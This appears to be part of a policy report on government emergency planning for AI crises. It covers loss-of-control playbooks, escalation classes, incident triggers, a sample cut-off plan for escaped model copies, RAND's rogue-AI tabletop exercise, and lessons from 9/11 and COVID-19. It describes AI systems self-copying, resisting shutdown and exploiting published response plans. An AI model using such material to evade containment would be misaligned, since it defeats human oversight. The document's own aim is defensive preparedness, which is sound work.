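Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, divide the work between developers and governments. Developers would write escalation protocols, train staff in them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, and consider making reports compulsory. The weak point is detection, which now relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains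 control of significant resources before anyone notices. Their proposal still lacks a trigger for a government emergency response.

Apollo Research's playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), helps with part of that gap. It sorts loss of control into three degrees, according to how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events.
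- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Without such distinctions, officials may "cry wolf" over minor failures and make the public sceptical of serious ones. Most of the playbook consists of steps to take before anything goes wrong. Organisations would look at where they use an AI system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what they permit it to do, then limit all three to what the task requires. This sacrifices convenience and speed but avoids the collateral damage that a shutdown causes. Stix and colleagues also want emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact, since they expect dangerous malfunctions to remain possible even if researchers succeed in aligning AI with human wishes.

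Gruetzemacher is the most specific about who may take which actions. The proposed response depends on whether an AI system is working against people. Circuit-breakers suit accidents, and operators can reset them soon afterwards. A system that resists will adapt, so officials escalate in steps. Each step needs approval from a higher level and stays in force until officials have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much critical infrastructure the response would have to disrupt.

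| Class | If a system resists | If systems fail by accident | Who decides | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Developer or site operator | At most one data centre |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks | National authorities | Severe economic damage, broken supply chains |
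| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries | Highest political level | Food, water and medical supplies for perhaps billions of people |

Circuit-breakers rarely suit Class 2, because one false alarm would be a catastrophe. Circuit-breakers should also fail safe, disconnecting the system if they break.

The model on rented computers is in the brief phase Gruetzemacher describes, when a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. A Class 0 measure might end the incident then, but a few days later it could take a Class 1 measure. This is a good reason to plan the easy early steps in the most detail.

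Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class at roughly the damage the response itself would do. Keeping the response proportionate is sensible, but an official who waited for the damage to reach that level would act late. Suppose cutting off a network costs $8 billion, and an incident has done $1 billion of damage by the end of the first day, with the total doubling daily. Acting on the fourth day, when the damage reaches $8 billion, would bring the total cost to $16 billion, compared with $9 billion for acting at the end of the first day. Officials should compare the cost of acting with the damage they still expect, even though that means relying on a forecast.

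The scheme leaves out detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it includes too little on coordination between countries. The lack of coordination matters most at the top of the scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has already spread around the world. He also thinks that one country acting alone at short notice would take large risks and probably fail, so coordination has to come first. The part of a Class 2 plan that a government can draft by itself may therefore be the least useful.

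The measures proposed for China are based on what a model can do. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want regulators to require if-then commitments from leading developers. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes. They also propose some emergency measures. Computing providers would watch for signs of a model copying itself and could cut off its hardware, developers would suspend access to a dangerous model, and outside experts vetted by officials in advance could help with repairs. The collateral damage is mostly lost service, as when Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024.

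These triggers depend on companies writing thresholds and keeping to them. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had not published the frameworks they promised, including all three Chinese signatories. Chinese guidance issued in September 2025 already sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, so officials there could attach compulsory measures to those levels.

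### Plans for a change of policy

Some plans prepare a government to change its strategy, which takes longer than stopping a model. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) bases its case for such plans on recent American history. National security leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope for a stable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the underlying forces beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult scenarios, so they had to rethink their strategies in a hurry.

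Chorev and Predd apply this to AI without relying on a forecast. They argue that leaders should be ready to adapt to events that could happen this decade, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, and that some ideas that look infeasible now will seem obvious afterwards.

Their three cases show that leaders without plans had to scramble, but not that a plan would have helped. A strategist in 2000 who planned for the worst form of every visible trend would have produced dozens of plans, and nobody has counted how many would have been wrong. The argument for planning ahead is stronger for options that fit several events. CNAS proposes one such option, in which the White House science office would work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing, to use if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Many different incidents might make that plan necessary,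 and its text would hardly change from one to another.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants options ready for a much larger change. His argument in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* has four steps:

1. AI will greatly speed up the design, building and deployment of complex systems, including weapons and defences.
2. No country can reliably predict how fast AI will advance, what its rivals will build or who would win a war fought with it. That uncertainty will last, so a strategy of winning outright is very risky.
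3. Asking governments to abandon that strategy now would be unrealistic, but growing risks may eventually break the consensus behind it.
4. By then AI will make it possible to deploy defences and verification quickly. The shortage will be of worked-out ideas, so people should develop those now.

He proposes three kinds of preparation. Analysts would study how AI could help countries deploy defensive and verification systems quickly, and how governments' views of their own interests might shift. Informal contacts would spread the ideas among influential thinkers in rival countries. He hopes for a pivot "late in the game, but before a crisis".

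Drexler's proposal avoids part of Dafoe's objection that early blueprints for international control will almost certainly fail, because Drexler asks for a range of options and for people who understand them. Drexler also answers those who would leave planning to future AI systems. He expects AI to help with the details, but a leader under pressure is more likely to choose an option that trusted advisers have discussed for years.

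The last step, verification between rivals, is the weakest because it needs inspectors, access to secret sites and consent, and faster engineering supplies none of these. Drexler thinks credible timelines for changing military forces might run to years, though he allows that events could compress them into months. His plan also has no trigger beyond mounting pressure. If the crisis comes before leaders feel that pressure, his options may arrive too late to prevent it, though they could still shape the settlement afterwards.

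### Building a plan from reusable parts

The basic method for writing a plan is well established. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) describes five steps for cyberattacks: survey the threats, set objectives, develop possible courses of action, draft the plan and assess what could make it fail. The last step is easy to skip, but it is where planners would notice the assumptions discussed earlier.

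Planners can save work by writing parts that fit several plans. Suppose a government wants plans for four crises, and each plan needs eight parts. Writing them separately means writing 32 parts. If all four plans can share five parts, such as the contact list, the method for identifying a model, the evidence procedure, the cut-off order and the public statement, the government needs to write only 17 (five shared parts plus three for each plan). A changed phone number then needs correcting only once. But a mistake in a shared part affects every plan, so the shared parts deserve the most testing.

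A cut-off part for unexplained copies of a model might fit on half a page:

- **Starts when:** a developer confirms that a copy of its model is running on machines outside its control, or can't rule this out within six hours.
- **Decides:** the duty minister, or a named deputy if the minister hasn't answered after 30 minutes.
- **Action:** the provider saves evidence and disconnects the machines from the network, but leaves them switched on.
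- **Known damage:** other customers on those machines lose service. The provider checks first whether any of them is a hospital.
- **Ends when:** the developer and the AI security institute both confirm that no copy is still running.
- **Owner and expiry:** the head of the institute's incident team, with approval valid for twelve months.

Without the six-hour limit, a developer that is unsure or waiting for its lawyers would hold up the response indefinitely. The part also works whether a thief, an employee or the model itself made the copy.

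Different parts of a plan should expire at different times. Contact details might last three months and the cut-off order a year. Some events, such as a new law or a new kind of model, should invalidate a part immediately. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and any government plan that relied on that pause became wrong the same day.

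The minister's advance approval should expire, but the plan should remain usable. In a crisis after the expiry date, responders can still follow its steps, but someone has to make a new decision to authorise them. A reminder a month before that date gives the plan's owner time to renew the approval. Without an expiry date, an official could use an old approval to shut down a service that hospitals have come to depend on since the minister signed.

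### Triggers that start in time

A trigger can fail by firing too late or not at all. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two needed an alert, and three were screened out.

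Three kinds of event go straight to the highest level, whether or not anyone has been harmed: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The precedent is the International Health Regulations, under which a government must report a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before there is proof of harm because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer may know that its weights have been stolen but not what the thief is doing with them.

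Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. On one reading, California's SB 53 counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act also requires actual harm in nearly every category. These definitions determine when a company must report an incident. If a government used them to trigger its plan for stolen weights, the plan would start only after the thief had used the model.

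Numerical thresholds can also miss serious events. California's law sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both. The EU's rules for financial firms use several smaller measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. Firms must also combine incidents that share a root cause. Combining incidents would have helped with the non-consensual sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 an hour at its peak. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, but together they were severe.

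Some harms are ongoing, so a response plan can't be triggered by their onset. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A plan triggered by any such case would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud. If the plan allowed for a rise of one fifth, for example, it would be triggered at 0.084%, or about 600,000 people. This approach requires agreed categories and continuous data collection, but developers hold most of the data and have the least reason to report it.

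The criteria first require that AI contributed to the incident, which is awkward for planners who want triggers to work before they know the cause. They excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This requirement makes sense for an AI body with limited staff. In a designed pandemic, though, evidence that a model helped might take weeks to appear, so the disease alone has to trigger the health plan. The criteria do leave out intent, partly because responders can rarely determine it early on.

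The study's ten cases can't represent every kind of incident, and other assessors might have judged them differently. It also looked mainly for incidents that triggers miss, and it doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms. Company triggers have another gap because, as Mengesha points out, they are sorted by type of hazard. A cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems could set off neither the cyber trigger nor the biological one.

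### False matches, disclosure and missing owners

A plan does harm when officials apply it to the wrong crisis. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real escapes and raises a false alarm on 1% of days, and a real escape happens once in ten years. Over that decade, officials can expect about 36 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so roughly one alarm in 40 is real. Those odds justify an automatic step that disrupts little, such as saving evidence or isolating one machine. They barely justify the $2 billion shutdown, and they are far too low to justify cutting off a country's power. Requiring a second, independent sign before each more disruptive step would remove most of the false alarms but cause some delay.

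Confusing an accident with a hostile system is harder to prevent, and Gruetzemacher says little about how responders would tell them apart. Responders who mistake a hostile system for an accident may reset the circuit-breakers within hours and let it out again, while those who make the opposite mistake may keep a harmless service offline for weeks. One partial remedy is to disconnect first and make every system restart in a restricted diagnostic mode, which Gruetzemacher recommends after any loss-of-control incident. Restarting after an accident would then take longer, but a hostile system wouldn't regain its access automatically.

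Publishing a plan also shows attackers where the weak points are. A thief would learn from the six-hour limit in the sample how long to keep the developer uncertain, and could use a list of providers with cut-off agreements to identify those without one. AI systems that learn from public text might pick up the same information. But secrecy has drawbacks too. A foreign provider can't follow instructions it has never seen. Gruetzemacher also thinks that a credible threat of containment might deter a hostile system from trying to take control, but the system would have to know about the threat.

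It makes sense to publish who may act, on what legal basis and with what limits, and to restrict contact lists, time limits and known gaps to the people who need them. Outsiders can then hold officials to the published part. Gomez and colleagues judged that describing the gaps in public laws posed little risk, since anyone can read the laws and legislators need to know what to fix. Publishing can also improve a country's assessment in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which is based partly on whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements to coordinate, and whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. The assessment draws on evidence such as official websites and exercise reports, so a good secret plan might not count.

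A country could meet the first of those criteria with a document that nobody has opened since its launch. When many bodies share the work in a plan, it can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. Somani and colleagues address several recommendations jointly to developers, AI security institutes and government departments, and Zhang and colleagues assign monitoring for self-copying models to computing providers and "relevant authorities". Shared assignments are reasonable in research, which can't settle a government's internal disputes, but in a plan each body could assume that another was doing the work.

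Owning a plan need not take much staff time. Kotila and colleagues list the work that follows a plan's approval, including distributing it, training people with it, testing it, recording lessons and updating it. If that takes one month a year for each plan, four plans need a third of one person's time. The owner should be a post with a budget for that time and the authority to require other agencies to answer test calls. A new owner could call everyone on the contact list before signing for the plan, to find out which numbers no longer work.

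## Exercises that include surprises

Officials can run an exercise before a crisis to find out whether the people who answer test calls could agree on what to do, which the calls alone don't show. If the players know the script, though, a good result may mean only that they remember it.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, the organisation has run hundreds of "Day After" AGI games, which simulate the disruption that advanced AI could cause. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person.) Rich Girven of RAND says the games' aim is preparedness, not prediction. In October 2025, Smith and colleagues reported on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months that year with 50 players in total.

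Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The format allows 10 to 16 players, and these groups had 11 to 14. The players acted as the president's security committee, and a RAND facilitator chaired the meeting. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to do and advise the president. The second turn is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories for no known reason. The players give new advice and then look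 back at their first choices.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. A terrorist attack might call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted alone, America would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while mobilising against it. If officials thought the three suspects equally likely, a decisive response to any one of them would have a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Fear of further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive measures.

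Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these options "no-regret" because they made sense whoever was responsible, although isolating a data centre would still harm its customers.

Players asked for both general capacity and a plan. They wanted analysts who could quickly examine an AI model and trace an attack, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China. They also wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They expected to need this plan no matter who had attacked, so it is closer to general capacity than a plan for one particular attacker would be.

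### What players want and what would work

An exercise like this can show what experienced people want and where they disagree, and it is much better to have those arguments before a crisis. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, for example, and could not agree on whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

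The exercise can't show whether the measures would work. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so no decision in the first turn could have stopped the agents from spreading. Players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, because a compromised system might ignore a remote order. No one had to test or pay for such a switch. The report lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks without prices, so a planner who can afford only three of the twelve still has to work out which ones to choose.

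Counting how many groups asked for something is a poor way to choose. In the second turn, all four groups recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group raised the need for secure communications, pointing out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that all four groups' advice depended on.

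The evidence has other limits. According to the report, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only one run consisted entirely of current or former officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between groups may partly reflect those changes. The surprise was also ordinary, since players already suspected a rogue AI agent in the first turn.

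More runs would give a clearer picture of what people want. Shenk and colleagues drew on ten exercises with 119 participants for their report on an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three more, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. RAND may also let future Robot Insurgency players trace the attack quickly, or give them draft playbooks to criticise. Comparing groups with and without the tracing ability would show whether it changes their decisions, but the facilitator would still guarantee that the trace is correct.

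### Pilots who meet an unfamiliar emergency

Aviation researchers can measure results that RAND can't, because a flight simulator calculates how the aircraft responds to every movement of the controls. In a study published in 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the same emergencies came in forms they had not practised, they frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributed this to drills in which pilots know what is coming and so never practise recognising it.

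Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that the earlier experiment had no reported check that the pilots were really surprised. In their own experiment, they put 20 airline pilots through an aerodynamic stall twice, once with a warning and once without. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot should start by pushing the nose down. Half the pilots had the expected stall first. To mislead the pilots, the researchers said that the stall practice was over and a study of spatial illusions had begun.

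When warned of the stall, 16 of the 20 pilots made the right first move. Without a warning, six did, and the average response time roughly doubled, from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Fourteen pilots followed fewer of the recovery steps when surprised, and none followed more. The researchers had asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began, so looking away probably explains some of the delay. All 20 still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, warns that surprise can make people drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

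Landman told PsyPost (2018) that the study showed the danger of ignoring surprise, but it was still unclear how to train for it. The same group then tested one method. Ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a predictable order, knowing what would fail. Ten others practised the same kinds of failure in a mixed order, with changes in the wind and in the timing and side of the fault. They learned what had failed only after the first run in each pair. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

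In the test, one engine slowly lost power and then the rudder almost stopped working. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. Four pilots in that second group lost control in the air. Yet during practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify the faults. A trainer who judged the two methods by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the one that prepared pilots less well for the test.

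The pilots also faced a fault unlike anything they had practised, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. The groups showed no significant difference in how quickly they identified it. With only ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the result suggests that varied practice teaches principles that carry over to new combinations of practised problems, and it gives no evidence that such practice makes people better at handling surprises in general. The tests came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

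Familiar drills still have some value. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, trainees flew better and felt less anxious during an unexpected event in a single-engine aircraft, where they had practised it regularly, than in a twin-engine one. The twin-engine emergencies were also harder, so familiarity may explain only part of the difference.

In a review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) call the idea of training for resilience "somewhat controversial", because a response that people have rehearsed is no longer a response to the unknown. They also report that some pilots with few flying hours used their past experience to manage an unexpected event, while some with many hours did not. Seniority is therefore weak evidence that an official would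 cope with a surprise.

These results apply only loosely to governments. A pilot has seconds to act and one set of controls, and the aircraft follows known physical laws. Ministers have hours or days, argue with each other, and give orders to organisations that may not obey. Hancock and colleagues found little research on how teams handle the unexpected. In most AI crises, nobody knows the correct first move. The experiments still give planners good reason to distrust results from scripted drills and to vary their practice.

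### Designing a surprise exercise

Suppose a government has written and drilled plans for an escaped model, a designed disease, an attack on the power grid and a seizure of power. Organisers can test its teams with a scenario kept out of all that planning. The faulty model update would work, and they might already have used it as a test on paper. Unlike Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, the exercise would go beyond the listed worst cases.

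The exercise could start with three hospitals reporting wrong drug doses. Early signs suggest that an intruder has changed patient records, and the government's cyberattack plan recommends isolating the hospitals' networks. But the cause is a faulty AI model that the hospitals run on their own machines, so isolating them would block the developer's correction. Two hours later, a bank with no connection to the hospitals reports strange loan decisions, and a court finds errors in its case summaries.

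| Surprise | How organisers create it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenario | A separate team writes the story and keeps it secret | Work that no plan covers |
| No notice | Officials know only that an exercise will come within six months | The duty system on an ordinary morning |
| Missing key person | The duty minister agrees to ignore all calls | Whether the deputy knows the job and may sign |
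| Failed channel | The crisis line goes dead at the start | Whether anyone tries the second route |
| Wrong first diagnosis | Early reports point to an intruder and later ones contradict it | How fast the team changes its mind |

If an exercise makes one person unavailable, it should be someone the team depends on. Organisers can find that person by counting whose name appears most often in the plans. They should also describe it in advance as a general emergency exercise rather than an AI exercise, because a team that expects AI trouble will suspect the model from the first call.

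Every message needs a label that identifies it as part of an exercise, and everyone needs a code word for stopping the exercise if a real emergency starts. The labels reduce the surprise a little, but without them somebody might take a message as real and, for example, disconnect a hospital.

If a team fails an exercise that includes all five surprises, organisers may not know which one caused the failure. Testing every combination would take 32 exercises (2⁵), or 16 years at two a year. It is more practical to start with one or two surprises, add others later and log the time of every decision to see where the team lost time.

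Organisers can also make a few parts of an exercise real. An official could phone the company's duty number, a cloud provider could disconnect a harmless test machine, and one hospital ward could practise its paper procedures with invented patients. These tests show whether the equipment and agreements work, whereas in a discussion exercise players say "we call the company" and the facilitator assumes that somebody answers. However, a harmless machine doesn't resist disconnection as a hostile AI system might.

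### Scoring the result

The clock starts when the first report arrives, and observers record four measures:

- **Time to name a lead.** This ends when three agencies, asked separately, give the same name.
- **Time to reach the company.** This ends when an official speaks to someone who can withdraw the update. A voicemail doesn't count.
- **Time to drop the first diagnosis.** This ends when the team cancels the orders that depended on it.
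- **Share of actions improvised.** This is the number of actions that appear in none of the government's plans, divided by all the actions the team took.

Judges sort the possible tasks before the exercise so that they can tell general capacity from recall of the script. In an invented example, they list eight useful tasks that existing plans cover, such as saving evidence, and 12 that no plan covers, such as finding out who else uses the faulty version and deciding which past court rulings need review. They also list four steps that are in a plan but would do harm in this crisis, including isolating the hospitals. Two duty teams first take part in a scripted drill on the escaped model, and then each team faces the faulty update separately.

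| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the scripted drill | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Planned tasks completed | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Unplanned tasks completed | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Harmful planned steps taken | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Share of actions improvised | 3 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Time to name a lead | 95 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time to reach the company | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |
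| Time to drop the first diagnosis | 5 hours | 2 hours |

Team A looks much better in the scripted drill. In the surprise exercise, it completes 88% of the planned tasks but only 25% of the unplanned ones, while Team B completes 63% and 67%. The planned tasks measure recall and the unplanned tasks measure general capacity. A single score for useful tasks (10 of 20 for Team A, 13 of 20 for Team B) would hide that Team A needs varied practice and perhaps more people who understand AI models, while Team B needs to learn the plans.

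Team A's good memory also does harm, because the team carries out three of the four steps that don't fit the crisis. It reaches the company first because it knows the contact list, but takes longer to name a lead because its plan depends on the missing minister. The share of actions improvised (23% for Team A and 57% for Team B) means little without the judges' list, because Team B's share would be the same even if all eight of its improvised actions had been useless.

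Chance affects these scores too. A team with an even chance of completing each unplanned task would complete eight or more of the 12 about one time in five, so one exercise can't establish that Team B is better. A team may also find a good solution that the judges didn't think of. The judges can count it if two of them separately agree that it would have achieved the same result.

As in the test on paper, a held-out scenario works only once, so organisers need a new one for each exercise and can add the old one to the ordinary drills. They can reuse a missing official and a dead phone line, as long as they change which official and which line.

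## Judging preparations by real crises

Even a surprise exercise tests responders only on problems that its organisers thought of, whereas a real crisis can bring problems that nobody expected. After a crisis, officials can compare what they had prepared with what responders needed, and correct their earlier ratings and budgets. Public inquiries collect much of the evidence, but they mostly try to explain what went wrong, and planners also need to know which preparations helped.

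### A four-way audit

The auditor starts with two lists. The first contains everything responders used, such as people, rooms, legal powers, contacts and equipment, taken from logs, messages and interviews. The second contains everything the organisation had prepared, taken from its budgets and plans. Without the second list, the audit would miss every preparation that nobody touched. The auditor then puts each item into one of four groups:

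- **Used as planned.** It existed before the crisis and did the job it was made for.
- **Adapted.** It existed before the crisis, but responders changed it or gave it a different job.
- **Improvised.** Responders made or arranged it during the crisis.
- **Useless.** It existed before the crisis and didn't help, because it didn't fit, it broke or nobody used it.

The adapted and useless groups give a rough measure of how much preparation carries over from one crisis to another. If an organisation had made ten preparations for a different crisis and responders made real use of four, about 40% carried over, counting each one equally.

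For improvised items, the auditor also records how long they took and what harm the delay caused. Something that staff put together in an afternoon doesn't need to be prepared next time, while something that took ten weeks probably does. These times help check the matrix of scenarios and capabilities, in which raters had to guess what a competent government could improvise. The auditor should time the items in the first group too, because a preparation can work as designed and still be too slow.

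### New York's emergency operations centre

On 11 September 2001, New York's emergency operations centre, where city agencies met to coordinate, was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, across the street from the twin towers. It had opened two years earlier at a cost of about $13 million. Staff left it that morning, the building collapsed in the late afternoon, and the city had no backup site.

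The staff worked from the police academy at first. Within days they had rebuilt the centre at Pier 92, a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson River. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, studied the recovery in *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003). They concluded that the organisation had survived the loss of its building. Staff kept their roles, and people from different agencies already knew each other. The city, its neighbours and the federal government also had enough people, space and equipment to make up for the lack of a backup site.

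The staff and their working relationships belong in the first group of the audit, and Pier 92 belongs in the second. The city had booked the pier for a 12 September exercise in handing out medicine after a biological attack, so it was free and partly equipped. Preparations for biological attack were useful again that autumn, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax. The host who introduced Rotanz, who had led the city's bioterrorism planning and helped to rebuild the centre, credited the city's disease surveillance and system for distributing medicine with enabling staff to handle the letters (Rotanz 2002). A host's praise is weak evidence of how well these preparations worked, but it shows that responders used them.

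The largest improvised measure on September 11, 2001 was the evacuation of lower Manhattan by water, which nobody had planned. Ferries, tugs and private boats carried between 300,000 and 500,000 people. The Center for Technology in Government's *Information, Technology, and Coordination*, a study based on 29 interviews, also describes ingenious solutions that used capabilities few people had known about.

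The operations centre's building was useless. A dependency check would have found the problem, because terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. The 9/11 Commission, the government's inquiry into the attacks, reported that some people had questioned the site. Fire chiefs in the North Tower also tested a radio repeater, which boosted firefighters' signals inside the towers, thought it was broken and switched to other channels. The Commission found that the repeater worked, but that nobody had pressed the second of two buttons on its console.

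Both towers had fallen within 102 minutes of the first impact, so the rebuilt centre helped with the recovery but came too late for the rescue. The case is good evidence that staff and relationships survive the loss of their equipment, but little evidence about the first two hours. New York also has unusually many spare buildings and trained people, whereas a small town that lost its only operations room might have nothing to adapt.

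### Britain's influenza plan

Britain entered the COVID-19 pandemic believing it was "one of the best-prepared countries in the world", according to VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, examined that belief using more than 200 witness statements and evidence from 68 witnesses at public hearings (NHS Providers, 2024). Its *Module 1 Report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

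That judgement is of the strategy as a whole, but the many parts of the planning behind it performed very differently. This table covers a selection of those parts, and its items and verdicts are based on the public record as well as the Inquiry.

| Preparation | Made for | In COVID-19 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advisory group (SAGE) | Any emergency | Met from 22 January 2020 | Used as planned |
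| Ready-made protocol for studying patients | Any new infection | Hospitals used it from the first weeks | Used as planned |
| Draft influenza bill | Influenza | Basis of the Coronavirus Act of 25 March 2020 | Adapted |
| Oxford's research on a MERS vaccine | Another coronavirus | Basis of a vaccine in use by January 2021 | Adapted |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Influenza | Two weeks' supply or less of most items, and no gowns | Adapted, in part |
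| Stockpile of antiviral drugs | Influenza | Made for a different virus | Useless |
| 2011 strategy document | Influenza | Officials virtually abandoned it | Useless |
| Paying the wages of idle workers | – | Announced 20 March, open for claims a month later | Improvised |
| Mass testing and contact tracing | – | National service from 28 May | Improvised |

Five of these items were made for a different disease, and three of the five helped. The drugs depended on the biology of influenza, so they did not help. The draft bill covered measures that any epidemic requires, such as bringing retired nurses back to work and relaxing the rules on registering deaths. Most of its text still applied, and ministers had a law within weeks. An auditor who assessed "the influenza plan" as one item would have missed the difference between the drugs and the bill.

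The delay had different consequences for the two improvised items. The tax office could pay wages within a month because it already had payroll records for nearly every employer. Officials had nothing comparable to build on for testing. They stopped most testing outside hospitals on 12 March because they had too few tests, and the national tracing service started 77 days later, after the first wave had peaked. One of the main flaws the Inquiry identified was the lack of a testing and tracing system that could grow quickly.

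Nobody had built one because planners assumed that a pandemic would spread whatever the government did, so they concentrated on coping with the consequences. That view is defensible for influenza, which passes quickly from person to person. But the whole strategy depended on it, and Hallett criticised the failure to think enough about prevention. Better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

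The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. In autumn 2025 the government held Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. The exercise simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus, which is neither influenza nor a coronavirus.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had planned for a disease much closer to COVID-19. In 2015 a traveller brought in MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. It infected 186 people and killed 38, and the public was angry at how officials handled it. The government then hired more disease investigators and opened an operations centre staffed around the clock. New laws let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency and investigators trace contacts through phone locations and card payments.

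These preparations worked in 2020. On 27 January, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, health officials met companies and asked them to develop tests. Regulators approved the first one eight days later. By the end of June the country had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from COVID-19, while Britain had recorded more than 40,000, about a hundred times as many per person.

The most useful Korean preparations came from one specific crisis, but they were fairly general. Emergency approval of tests and legal access to tracing data would help against almost any new infection. They were valuable because they gave staff powers that they had a recent reason to want and had practised using. The powers also did harm. Local authorities published patients' movements, and when an outbreak began in Seoul's nightclubs in May 2020, some gay men feared that a positive test would reveal their sexuality.

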